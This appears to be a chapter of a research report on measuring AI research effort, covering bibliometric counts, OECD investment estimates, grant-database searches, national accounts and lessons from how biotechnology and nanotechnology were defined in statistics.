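A keyword search looks for terms such as "neural network" in titles and abstracts. CSET's list had 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. Such lists go out of date as the vocabulary changes, and they miss technical papers that never use a general term for AI. They also pick up papers that mention AI only in passing. To reduce that error, Galindo-Rueda, an OECD statistician, counted only papers with at least two AI keywords.

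Software assigns subject codes by comparing a paper's text with descriptions of each field, drawn from Wikipedia and the sources cited there. A paper counts if artificial intelligence or machine learning is among its three closest subfields.

CSET trained a classifier on arXiv papers, using the subject labels that authors choose and volunteer editors correct. It then applied the classifier to the rest of the literature. In a test on arXiv papers not used in training, 89% of the papers the classifier marked as AI had an AI label, and it marked 87% of all the papers with that label.

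Citation clusters are groups of papers that cite one another heavily. If most of the classified papers in a cluster are about AI, the whole cluster counts as AI research. This brings in papers in languages that the classifier cannot process, but CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that clusters do not correspond neatly to topics.

Together, the four methods picked out 5 million papers, but all four agreed on only 595,000 (12%). Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for English-language papers. Its 81% score is somewhat inflated, because many of the conference papers were also in its training data. It still missed a 2018 paper on optimisation algorithms from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Optimisation is the mathematics behind training a model, so some of the missing papers may matter a great deal to frontier AI.

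None of these methods is designed to separate frontier AI from other AI research. The closest is ETO's newer count of papers on large language models, which uses a Google language model to summarise each paper in a sentence and then classify whether the paper is about developing such models. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 of these papers between 2019 and 2024, around 7% of all English-language AI papers, compared with about 10% for medical applications of AI.

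### Whole and fractional counts

If two researchers in the United States and one in China write a paper together, whole counting gives each country one paper, so the national totals add up to two papers although only one exists. Fractional counting gives the United States two-thirds of a paper and China one-third.

Stanford HAI uses whole counting, and so does CSET, according to Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025). The National Science Board uses fractional counts for the volume of research and whole counts for highly cited papers.

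Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often write papers with foreign colleagues. In 2024, 69% of British science and engineering papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 41% of American papers and 16% of Chinese papers. If each country received half the credit for its international papers, switching from whole to fractional counting would reduce Britain's total by about 35%, America's by 21% and China's by 8%.

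The difference can be larger for a laboratory. If one of its employees writes a paper with nine university researchers, the laboratory gets credit for a whole paper under full counting and a tenth of a paper under fractional counting. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring labour, though it assumes that all ten people did equal work. It also gives no extra credit to a laboratory that supplied all the computing.

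### Two current counts compared

Stanford HAI and CSET both publish counts through 2024. The CSET figures below come from ETO's country tables, and the total is an estimate based on the rounded shares in those tables.

| | Stanford HAI | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | 2019–2024 |
| AI papers | 258,000 | About 1.85 million, or 310,000 a year |
| Fields covered | Computer science | All |
| China's share | 17.8% | 25% |
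| India's share | 7.6% | 10% |
| United States' share | 7.3% | 14% |

ETO's yearly average is higher than Stanford HAI's figure for 2024, even though ETO's average includes earlier years with fewer papers. Much of the difference probably comes from which fields each source covers. In the OECD data for 1996 to 2016 that Galindo-Rueda analysed, computer science accounted for only slightly more than a third of AI papers.

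Stanford HAI's national shares are low partly because 39% of its papers have no known country. If those papers were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share would be 29%, and India and the United States would each have about 12%. India's slight lead over the United States in this count may also reflect timing. Indian output tripled between 2019 and 2024, so India's share in 2024 alone must be higher than its 10% average in the ETO data.

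The ranking of countries is no more stable when analysts use citations to identify the papers that matter. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that, for 2017 to 2022, American authors contributed to 36% of each year's most-cited 10% of AI papers and Chinese authors to 31%. In the current tables, for 2019 to 2024, China has 33% and the United States 24%. Chinese research has certainly become more influential, but some of the change may come from the method, because ETO rebuilt its data on authors' employers between the two editions. Among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, Stanford HAI still found more with American authors (46) than with Chinese ones (41), so which country comes first can also depend on whether the analyst looks at the top 10% or the top 100.

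### What frontier laboratories publish and withhold

Microsoft published 4,641 AI papers between 2019 and 2024, more than any other company in ETO's tables. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, ranks seventh with 1,834, ahead of Meta with 1,746. OpenAI and Anthropic are both outside the top ten, so each published fewer papers than Nvidia, which ranks tenth with 1,614. Using these counts to measure frontier AI research effort would therefore place State Grid well ahead of both laboratories.

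Laboratories inside large groups are also hard to isolate. ETO does not link parts of an organisation to their parent, so authors who list their affiliation as "Google Research" can end up under a different name from those who list "Google Cloud Services".

Companies publish less of their most influential work than they used to. Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 in 2024. These figures may overstate the change, because the 2024 count excludes papers that companies wrote with universities. Google researchers alone contributed to seven of the top 100 that year.

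AI laboratories also limit what they publish. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important work on generative AI. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's data without their training code.

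If a laboratory doubles its research staff but stops publishing, a bibliometric count will show it in decline. Even in less extreme cases, the number of papers grows far too slowly to serve as a proxy for research effort. The table shows what a forecaster would conclude about the return to research if algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Measure of effort | Growth each year | Implied return to research |
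|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science, 2013–2024 | 1.09-fold | 13 |
| Papers on large language models, 2019–2024 | 1.6-fold | 2.4 |
| Staff at AI laboratories | 2.4-fold | 1.3 |

A return of 13 is implausible. The narrower count of language model papers gives a more reasonable figure, but people outside frontier laboratories wrote most of those papers.

### Author lists as headcounts

Laboratories often publish a technical report with a new model, and some of these reports list everyone who worked on it. These lists give only a rough headcount because each laboratory decides whom to include.

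OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors. Its GPT-4 report, published less than three years later, credits about 280 people. OpenAI grew quickly in those years, but it also changed whom it credited. The GPT-4 list includes people who worked on legal questions, communications and pricing. The report's arXiv record at first listed only "OpenAI" as the author, so a program that counted authors would have found one. Anthropic published its 2024 report on Claude 3 under the company's name alone. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors.

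Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 is unusually helpful because it states how much time contributors spent on the model. Core contributors worked on it for at least two-thirds of the project, and other contributors for at least a fifth. A hypothetical list of 200 core contributors and 300 others would represent 193 full-time equivalents over the life of the project if everyone only just met the threshold, and up to 400 if the core contributors worked on nothing else and the others came close to two-thirds. The estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even with a clear rule.

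DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, also from 2024, lists research and engineering staff, data annotators, and business and compliance staff separately, and marks people who have left. This at least lets an analyst remove names that don't belong in a count of researchers.

An author list for one model still leaves out people whose projects failed or whose work will appear in a later model. Adding up the lists for several models counts people more than once if they worked on more than one. The best use of author lists is to combine all of a laboratory's reports and papers from a year and count each name once. That gives a rough minimum for its technical staff, which an analyst can compare with other headcount sources, such as company statements and job-site profiles.

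Papers contain even less information about computing. DeepSeek is again an exception, since it reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. But that figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which usually account for most of the computing.

### Paper mills, AI-written papers and arXiv's limit

Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell places on the author list. Their output doubles every 1.5 years, according to research that the National Science Board cites. The Board warns that mills and AI-generated results can make raw counts misleading, so it also publishes figures for the most-cited 1% of papers. Counting only these should exclude most fraudulent papers, though a mill can arrange for its papers to cite one another.

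AI-written papers are harder to deal with, because many are neither fraudulent nor worthless. If a research group uses AI to write 20 papers a year instead of 10, its count doubles even if its staff and experiments stay the same. A bibliometric series then shows an increase in research when papers have only become easier to write.

Monthly submissions to arXiv, which cover physics and mathematics as well as AI, roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026, reaching 40,363. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In the announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

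Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (*Times Higher Education*, November 2026). That was about 4% more than in September, slightly above the 3% a month that doubling in two years implies. One month is too short to judge the policy, but there is no sign yet that it has reduced the total. Most researchers never submitted more than two papers a month, and co-authors can take turns submitting, so a group of five could still post ten papers a month.

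The limit also complicates comparisons over time. If prolific researchers hold papers back, combine them or post them elsewhere, arXiv's totals for late 2026 will be lower than they would have been under the old rules, even if the amount of research is unchanged.

### What paper counts do well

Bibliometric data are public, so researchers can check one another's counts and try a different definition on the same papers. A statistical office that changes a survey question cannot find out how companies would have answered it five years earlier, but an analyst with a new classifier can run it on every paper since 2010 and produce a consistent series. The OECD has used similar text methods to find AI projects among research grants.

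The data can also come out quickly. arXiv publishes monthly totals within weeks, whereas the American business survey takes about 20 months. Full databases are slower, and ETO warns that its data for the two most recent years may be materially incomplete. An apparent slowdown at the end of a series may therefore disappear once the missing papers are added.

Paper counts apply the same rules to nearly every country, so they avoid national differences in tax law and survey practice. But ETO has lost access to many journals published in China, and its public tables count only papers in English. Within those limits, papers are probably the best evidence of which topics open research is moving towards. ETO found that the number of papers on large language models grew almost tenfold between 2019 and 2024. No official R&D survey could show this growth because none has a category for large language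 models.

Papers also show where researchers move. ETO records an author's employer separately for each article, so a researcher who moves from Georgetown to Oxford appears under each university for the work done there. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI authors and inventors moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, based on a dataset that excludes China.

The same method can detect moves into frontier laboratories, but it often shows only the departure. A professor who published six papers a year may stop appearing in the data after joining a secretive laboratory. An analyst could track researchers who publish at leading conferences, count how many stop publishing each year, and check where they now work. This would give a partial record of the frontier laboratories' recruitment from open research. It would miss engineers who never published, who may make up a large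 part of the staff.

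## The OECD's estimates of AI investment and of publicly funded AI projects

Statisticians can also use counts of papers to estimate spending on AI research. If 15% of a country's papers are about AI, they might assume that about 15% of its research spending is too. The OECD used assumptions of this kind in 2025 to estimate how much the European Union invests in AI. In 2021, OECD researchers searched descriptions of government-funded projects for AI terms. Both efforts relied on records that weren't designed to measure AI, and neither result separates frontier AI from the rest. The 2025 estimate also depends heavily on the assumed shares, since the same spending totals can give €11 billion or €56 billion for the EU's AI research in 2023.

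### Four groups of investment

Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, start with totals that statisticians already publish, mostly in the national accounts. They multiply each total by an estimate of AI's share, which they call an AI intensity coefficient. In the table, ICT stands for information and communication technology.

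| Group | What it includes | Basis for AI's share | EU, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Pay of ICT specialists and university teachers, company training | University places, degree programmes, patents | €105.3 billion |
| Research and development | R&D investment | Average of AI's shares of patents and of papers | €33.4 billion |
| Data and equipment | Hardware, software and databases, telecoms equipment | AI patents as a share of ICT patents | €95.4 billion |
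| Other intellectual property products | Brands, design, knowledge of how to run the firm | AI's share of all patents | €22.9 billion |

The total is €257 billion, with a stated range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Private investment makes up 73% of it.

Only 13% of the total is R&D. The largest item, at €101 billion, is the pay of AI specialists, including those who install and run AI systems at ordinary companies. The national accounts would count only their pay for time spent creating software, but Fonteneau and colleagues count all of it because AI is still developing quickly. The resulting estimate may suit a government that wants to know how well its economy is preparing for AI, but it is far too broad to measure research effort.

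The OECD's broad definition also makes its total hard to compare with earlier estimates. European Commission researchers, who also used national accounts, estimated EU investment in AI at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. The OECD figure for 2023 is at least 16 times as large, and growth alone could not plausibly explain the difference.

### How an error in the share carries through

The calculation for French software uses a single share. AI patents filed in France in 2021 equalled 20.7% of ICT patents, and French investment in software and databases was about €91.2 billion in 2023:

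€91.2 billion × 0.207 = €18.9 billion

As a check, Fonteneau and colleagues averaged the patent share with their estimate of AI specialists as a share of all ICT specialists, which was 9.3% in France. Using the average, 15.0%, instead of the patent share lowers the estimate of French investment in AI software by €5.2 billion, to €13.7 billion. Any percentage error in the share produces the same percentage error in the estimate, and here each percentage point of the share adds about €0.9 billion.

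The baseline R&D estimate averages AI's shares of patents and papers, which are far apart. In Germany, AI accounted for 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of papers. Applying the average, 8.8%, to total R&D of about €123 billion gives €10.8 billion of AI research. Using patents alone would give €3.1 billion, and papers alone €18.5 billion. The same calculation for all 27 countries gives the range of roughly €11 billion to €56 billion, and there is no particular reason to think the true figure lies in the middle.

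The stated range for the EU leaves out most of this uncertainty. Fonteneau and colleagues multiplied each share by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. For AI's share of all patents, the standard deviation is about 0.024, so the average share of 3.1% rises only to about 3.2%, even though national shares run from zero to 8.2%. This gives R&D a very narrow range, while data and equipment can vary by 25% in either direction.

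Some of the national results are impossible or nearly so:

- Lithuania had more AI patents than ICT patents, because the two definitions only partly overlap. Its share is 133%, and its estimated investment in AI software (€1.74 billion) exceeds its investment in all software (€1.30 billion).
- Slovenia had no AI patents and no recorded AI specialists. Its AI investment comes to €69 million, almost all of it in R&D.
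- Romania's share of AI specialists is 57%. No count of such specialists was available, so Fonteneau and colleagues used university places on courses with AI content instead.

The totals can also mislead. Ireland's estimated AI research, at €4.3 billion, is larger than France's. R&D investment in the national accounts includes research assets bought from abroad, and multinational companies move a lot of intellectual property to Ireland. The OECD's *Investment* puts Irish R&D investment at 11.4% of GDP in 2023, but R&D performed in the country at only 1.5%. Applying the same AI share to R&D performed in Ireland would give about €0.6 billion.

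Patents are a weak guide to frontier AI. Patent offices publish applications, so a laboratory that wants to keep a training method secret does not apply for a patent. A patent also counts the same however many people use the product. The most recent patents in the calculation date from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, which may partly explain why the estimate of the EU's AI research grew by only 12.7% between 2019 and 2023.

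### A comparison with the American survey

Fonteneau and colleagues applied the same method to R&D in four countries outside the EU. Their estimate for the United States in 2023 is €89.8 billion, of which 74% was private. At that year's exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, the private part is $72 billion, not far from the $65 billion in the BERD survey.

The agreement is encouraging, but it may be a coincidence. The BERD figure was only $37 billion in 2022. A method that relies on shares that change slowly would probably have missed such a large increase, and so would have given far too high an estimate for 2022. The British estimate is even less reliable, since the paper gives about €10 billion in its text and €5.0 billion in a table.

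Japan could provide a better test because its statistics bureau asks about AI in the national R&D survey. *Indicators Related to AI Science, Technology, and Innovation* (2024), from Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT), breaks the answers down by sector. Researchers could compare these figures with the OECD method's estimate of €10.5 billion for Japan. The OECD plans to update the EU estimates for 2024 and 2025 when the underlying data are complete, according to its *Measuring AI investment*.

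### AI in the national accounts

Better totals should eventually come from the national accounts. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for these figures, which names AI as an asset for the first time. It replaces the 2008 edition's single class for software and databases with two, one for "computer software, including artificial intelligence systems" and one for data and databases. It encourages but does not require countries to report AI separately within the software class.

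The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new rules, recommends valuing training data separately from the AI software, because the owner may reuse the data. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, spending $3 billion on staff and computing and $1 billion on data. Statisticians would record $3 billion of AI software and $1 billion of data. If the data had no use beyond that model, they could record all $4 billion as AI software.

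According to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, statisticians will value purchased AI at its market price and AI that a company builds for itself at cost. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the cost method to produce conservative figures, because a successful model can be worth far more than it cost. Using costs helps when measuring research effort, because they reflect the labour and computing used more closely than a market price does. However, statisticians add a mark-up to the costs, which a forecaster would have to remove.

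The United Nations treats most cloud services as inputs that the customer uses up, not as the customer's investment. But if a customer has a long-term contract for particular servers and bears the operating risk, those servers count as the customer's own assets. Frontier laboratories sign many long contracts for computing, so small differences in the terms could determine whether billions of dollars are recorded as inputs or as investment. The rent for a training run should still be included in the value of the finished model, because it is part of what the model cost.

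The new rules don't help forecasters yet, because the OECD does not expect data under them for enough countries before about 2030. During the consultation on the AI proposals, the UN Statistics Division recorded concerns that countries might be unable to produce separate figures for software, AI, data and databases. Coyle and Poquiz, in *Making AI Count*, also expect difficulties in valuing AI investment and in tracking inputs that cross borders. For now, AI is most visible in the US national accounts as investment in data centres, which serve customers as well as researchers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) particularly emphasise this investment in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

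### Fundstat and the search through project descriptions

The earlier OECD attempt started from individual projects, so it did not rely on assumed shares. In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) tested a system called Fundstat on the databases of 13 public funding bodies and programmes from the European Commission and eight countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

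The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* identifies AI projects by searching their abstracts for key terms. The researchers combined two existing lists of AI terms, then used software that finds words with similar uses to add more, first from AI journals and then from the project databases. They removed the most ambiguous candidates and divided the rest into core and ambiguous terms. A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains one core term, such as "machine learning", or at least two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which may refer to a brain.

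As with counts of papers, researchers can rerun the search on old records when the vocabulary changes. No company or university has to fill in a form. The method also works on private databases, because the OECD can send its code to a funding agency, which runs it and returns only the totals.

The drawback is that a project counts either entirely as AI or not at all. A $5 million cancer study that uses machine learning to read scans would count in full, even if the AI took up only a tenth of the budget. The OECD deliberately included projects that use existing AI tools to make discoveries in other fields. When the researchers sorted the projects by topic, they found that about half of the 13 funders mainly supported applications of AI, in medicine or elsewhere, rather than general methods or fields such as computer vision.

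AI-related funding across the 13 sources rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Part of that seventeenfold increase arose because some databases did not cover the early years. Among the funders with complete data from 2008 to 2018, the total grew from $525 million to $2.2 billion, or about 15% a year. AI funding from the two American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), rose from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, according to the think tank ITIF (2021). The NSF, the British research councils, Innovate UK and the Dutch Research Council each spent between 10% and 15% of their research money on AI in 2019.

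Fundstat has since been used to study other subjects. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) used it to find pandemic research and compare the funding with scientific papers. Fonteneau and colleagues went back to national totals for their 2025 estimates, though they suggest that searching project databases could improve the shares.

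The two methods give very different estimates of public AI research. For the United States, Fonteneau and colleagues' figures imply about €23 billion ($25 billion) in 2023, more than 15 times what Fundstat found at the NIH and NSF in 2019. Some of the gap reflects four years of growth and the many American agencies that Fundstat did not cover. Some also comes from definitions, because Fonteneau and colleagues count all of education and health care as public, including research at private universities and hospitals, whoever pays for it. I would trust the project search more for the funders it covers, because someone can check its results by reading the abstracts.

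### Public budgets and company spending

By either method, governments now spend little on AI research compared with the leading companies. If funding from the 13 sources had kept growing at 15% a year after 2019, it would have reached about $8.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI's research expense that year was about $19 billion.

EU governments set aside €130.2 billion for R&D across all fields in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. That is $147 billion at about $1.13 to the euro. If all of these governments had given 15% of their R&D budgets to AI, the top of the range among Fundstat's leading funders, the total would have been about $22 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent at least $23 billion on research in the same year.

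Public budgets are not catching up either. OECD (2026) figures for the nine countries that had reported by March show a fall of more than 5% in 2025 after inflation, including a 7.9% fall in the United States. AI's share of these budgets may well have risen, but no official series shows by how much.

Leaving out civilian government grants therefore makes little difference to total spending on frontier AI, but it matters more for labour. Public money funds many of the academic researchers whom laboratories later hire, as well as open research that the laboratories can use for free. Grant figures may also understate computing, because a university team can often use a public supercomputer without paying the full cost from its grant.

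### What secret defence projects remove

None of Fundstat's 13 sources is a defence agency, so it omits DARPA, the American military's research agency, which ITIF credits with a critical role in AI innovation. Researchers can study some defence funding openly. For example, a 2022 study by Chowdhury, Link and van Hasselt, which cites Yamashita and colleagues, examines AI projects in the Defense Department's programme for small businesses. But a text search cannot find secret projects, because their abstracts are not published.

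The national accounts method may include spending on secret AI research without counting it as AI. Fonteneau and colleagues' totals include defence in the public sector, so secret research can be part of a country's R&D investment. But the estimate of AI's share comes from published patents and papers, so it would stay the same even if a government put half of its secret research budget into AI.

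This gap may be widening. In 2024 defence R&D budgets grew by 11.5% in the EU and 17.9% in Japan, while budgets for most other purposes in OECD countries shrank. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on publicly disclosed AI grants and $1 billion on secret AI projects. If the grants fall by 5% and the secret projects grow by 18%, recorded spending falls even though total spending rises by 6.5%.

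The statistics may include some secret work through the companies that do it. The BERD survey found that American businesses performed $2.4 billion of AI research in 2023 that others paid for, which would include government contracts. The survey would count classified projects only if companies reported them, and the published total does not separate government money from other customers' money.

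## How biotechnology and nanotechnology were classified

The wording of a definition of AI matters more in a survey, where each company has to apply it, than in a search of papers or grant abstracts, where analysts can apply one definition to every record. Statisticians faced this problem earlier with biotechnology and nanotechnology, which companies in many industries also use. Some figures come from assigning each company to an industry, and others from asking each company how much of its research concerns the technology. For nanotechnology in the United States, the two methods give results that differ by a factor of more than 100.

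### A sentence and a list for biotechnology

The OECD's *A Framework for Biotechnology Statistics* (2005) grew out of five expert meetings between 2000 and 2004. It defines biotechnology in one sentence, as the use of science and technology on living organisms, or on their parts, products and models, to alter materials and so produce knowledge, goods or services. This definition is deliberately broad and covers traditional activities, such as a brewer testing a new yeast, as well as all of modern biotechnology.

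To narrow its definition of biotechnology, the OECD added a list of techniques in seven groups: DNA and RNA, proteins and other molecules, cell and tissue culture, industrial processes, gene therapy and viral vectors, bioinformatics, and nanobiotechnology. The list still leaves some cases unclear. For example, it includes fermentation in bioreactors, which could cover brewing beer in a modern brewery's steel tanks.

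The list would not work alone either, because a company with a technique too new to be on it would have to report no biotechnology. The sentence lets that company recognise its work as biotechnology and enter it under "Other (please specify)". Statisticians can update the list from these entries. The OECD strongly recommends giving companies both the sentence and the list, and cites a Statistics Canada study in which survey results varied with how people understood the word "biotechnology".

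The recommended survey question asks whether a company did any biotechnology research and, if so, what percentage of its research spending went to biotechnology. The American AI question also asks for a percentage. The OECD separates companies that develop or apply the techniques from those that only buy the products, such as a detergent maker that buys enzymes. An AI survey needs the same rule because a bank might otherwise report its chatbot subscription as AI research.

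Countries were slow to adopt a common definition of biotechnology. In the early 2000s, 17 countries had official biotechnology statistics and about half used the OECD's provisional definition, according to CORDIS's *Countries with biotechnology statistics increase by almost 500 per cent*. The OECD (2006) still named differing definitions as an obstacle to comparing countries.

Revisions were slow too. The OECD reviewed the definition in 2008 and published its next proposal in January 2018. The additions included gene editing, gene drives, large-scale DNA synthesis and biosensing (Brennan, 2018, *OECD Takes a Stab at Redefining Biotechnology and Nanotechnology*). Researchers had demonstrated gene editing with CRISPR, now the best-known method, in 2012. *What is Biotechnology?*, from the industry association P-BIO, dates the update to 2016, which is still four years after that demonstration.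 The delay probably had little effect on the totals, because the 2005 list already included "genetic engineering". However, nobody could have used the old list to measure how much research had moved to gene editing.

### Size as the test for nanotechnology

The OECD's *Revised proposal for the revision of the statistical definitions* also defined nanotechnology with a sentence and a list. According to Brennan, the sentence covers work at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), "but not exclusively below 100 nanometres", where size-dependent effects usually make new applications possible.

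Research in any science could meet a test for nanotechnology based on size. The OECD (2009) found nanotechnology patents in many fields, though most were in electronics and materials. Computer chips are the largest case. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades, and when the smallest features fell below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, their ongoing research on smaller transistors began to meet the size test.

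The Census Bureau's first analysis of the nanotechnology economy mostly left out microelectronics because nobody knew what share of each company's work was nanotechnology. By 2022 every competitive chip had nanoscale features, so a later analysis included the whole sector, with revenue of $268 billion to $297 billion, according to JD Supra's *NNI Publishes Economic Impact Analysis of 20 Years of Nanotechnology Investments*.

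In the BERD survey, companies decide for themselves which of their research counts as nanotechnology. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components classed $28.6 billion of their $49.3 billion of research in 2022 as nanotechnology, according to NCSES. Including all research on chips with nanoscale features could raise that figure by as much as $21 billion, while including only research that exploits new size-dependent effects would probably remove much of it.

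### Classifying companies and classifying work

In 2014 American officials worked with the Census Bureau to add an industry code for nanotechnology research. Biotechnology research also has its own code. *NNI Reports Its Impact on the U.S. Economy* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2022) points out that a company can choose only one code, so a chipmaker that spends billions on nanotechnology will normally choose semiconductors.

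The table compares these specialist industries with the BERD survey's technology focus areas, the categories in which companies report a share of their research. The first column covers all research by the specialist companies, whatever the technology.

| | All research by the specialist industry, 2022 | Research on the technology in all industries, 2022 | Research on the technology in all industries, 2023 |
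|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | $282 million | $36.7 billion | $39 billion |
| Biotechnology | $10.2 billion | $117.1 billion | $136 billion |
| AI | No such industry | $37.0 billion | $65 billion |

The most recent figures for nanotechnology, $282 million and $39 billion, come from different years, but the gap is almost as large within 2022. The specialists did $162 million of nanotechnology research that year, so the industry code captured less than 0.5% of the nanotechnology total. Semiconductor manufacturers did 70% of the nanotechnology research in 2023, according to the National Science Board.

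The biotechnology code covers more of its field's research, but companies under that code still did at most 9% of biotechnology research in 2022. The National Science Board reports that drug manufacturers did 75%. The gap probably widens when biotechnology firms succeed, because a firm that starts selling its own drug may be reclassified from the research industry to drug manufacturing.

Even counts of the specialist companies differ. In the 2017 Economic Census, more than 3,700 companies with $42 billion of revenue described themselves as mainly doing nanotechnology research. The BERD survey found about 100 such companies in 2022. BERD leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, but the companies in the census had 46 employees on average. The census figure is also for revenue, not research spending. NCSES says that reporting by research service companies, a group that includes both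 specialist industries, is a source of error in BERD.

The rules for assigning a company to an industry can also place it outside its largest line of business. If a company has not reported its research by line of business, NCSES uses payroll, first choosing the broad sector with the most payroll and then an industry within it. If a company had 40% of its payroll in chip manufacturing, 30% in software publishing and 30% in data centres, NCSES would place it in the information sector, because software publishing and data centres both belong to that sector and together make up 60% of payroll.

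An industry code for AI research would work better than the one for nanotechnology because OpenAI and Anthropic specialise in AI. However, it would miss Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, whose parent companies have other main businesses. It might also miss OpenAI if statisticians classified it as a software publisher because it sells ChatGPT. Statisticians surveying AI research therefore have to ask companies about the work they do.

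### Labels that attract or repel money

A chemist who studies catalysts made of tiny particles can truthfully call the work chemistry, materials science or nanotechnology, but funding is a reason to choose nanotechnology. Funding for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001 totals more than $45 billion, counting the 2025 request, according to the National Science Board. Conversely, a food company may prefer to say that it does plant breeding because the public might oppose biotechnology, a possible barrier mentioned in the OECD's 2005 framework.

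After AI funding fell in the late 1980s, many computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and called their work machine learning, pattern recognition or informatics. A survey that asked only about "artificial intelligence" would have exaggerated the decline in AI research. Today the label attracts investors, so such a survey could overcount it.

Confidential surveys reduce this problem, because a company has no reason to try to impress the Census Bureau. But the person who fills in the form may rely on project names and budgets that managers chose to appeal to investors.

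A company may want to be called a "frontier laboratory" when it raises money, but not when the label brings legal duties. If a company that does a quarter of all frontier AI research rejects the label, the measured total falls by a quarter. It is safer to ask companies about facts, such as how many chip-hours they used to develop general-purpose models, than to ask whether they consider themselves frontier developers.

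### Old work under a new name

Some increases in the nanotechnology figures are hard to explain by new research alone. The total rose 46%, from $22.4 billion in 2020 to $32.7 billion in 2021, while all business research rose 12%. Outside semiconductor manufacturing, nanotechnology research rose from about $8 billion in 2022 to nearly $12 billion in 2023. Companies may have started new projects or applied the label to old ones. More than half of the 2020, 2021 and 2022 totals came from imputation and reweighting, so a few new answers from large companies could also have caused similar increases.

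Relabelling may also account for part of the 75% increase in American AI research in 2023. The survey could help measure this by adding a question that asks companies each year to re-estimate the previous year's AI share, using their current understanding of the term.

Suppose a company reports that 20% of its $1 billion research budget went to AI. The next year it reports 50% of $1.1 billion, so its AI research seems to have risen from $200 million to $550 million. When asked again about the first year, it puts the share at 40%, or $400 million. By that estimate, AI research grew by $150 million, and the other $200 million of the apparent increase was existing work newly classified as AI. This correction is approximate, since companies may misremember the earlier year, but it is better than leaving the figures uncorrected.

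A reorganisation at a frontier AI company can have the same effect. If a large company moves 2,000 product engineers into its AI laboratory, the laboratory's headcount rises by 2,000 even if the engineers keep doing the same work. Statisticians could ask the few companies involved directly about such moves.

### Definitions that fall behind

The OECD's *Developing a Statistical Framework for the Measurement of Enabling Technologies* (2012), a draft by a group of national experts, recommends definitions that will last at least five years, with a review every three to five years. A shorter lifespan would not justify the effort of getting everyone to agree. According to the draft, new developments tend to go into existing categories until their importance is clearer.

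The American form defines AI in terms of making machines intelligent, which is broad enough to include the AI agents of 2026. The total for AI should therefore remain usable, even if nobody can tell how much of it went to agents.

Frontier AI changes too quickly to keep the same definition for five years. If the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, it would become about 390 times as large in that time. A model at the frontier in 2023 may be routine to build by 2028, so the category has to drop old work as well as add new work.

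Frontier AI statistics could still follow the approach used for biotechnology. One stable sentence could define frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models, while statisticians revise a more specific test every year. The OECD told countries that added their own biotechnology techniques to keep publishing totals that excluded them. Similarly, a survey that changes its test for frontier AI should publish one year's figures under both the old and new tests.

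### Three ways to define the frontier

The specific test could use training compute, capability or a named list of companies. The table applies each option to five invented companies, with research spending in billions of dollars. The compute test includes a company if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations that year. The capability test includes one that has released a general-purpose model that scores close to the best. Statisticians drew up the named list at the start of the year.

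| Company | Research spending | Compute | Capability | Named list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with the best model | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory whose large new model disappointed | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient developer with a smaller training run | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory founded this year, still experimenting | 3 | No | No | No |
| Weather forecaster with a very large specialised model | 4 | Yes | No | No |
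| Total counted | | 34 | 22 | 32 |

The four companies working on general-purpose models spent $35 billion. The compute total comes closest to this figure only because its two errors nearly cancel out. It wrongly includes the weather forecaster's $4 billion and omits $5 billion that it should include.

A compute threshold is easy to check against a company's records, and some laws already use one. But it has the same weakness as the 100-nanometre limit, because ordinary progress brings more and more work within a fixed threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $185 million. If the cost per operation falls 30% a year, the same run costs about $31 million after five years, and many more companies can afford it.

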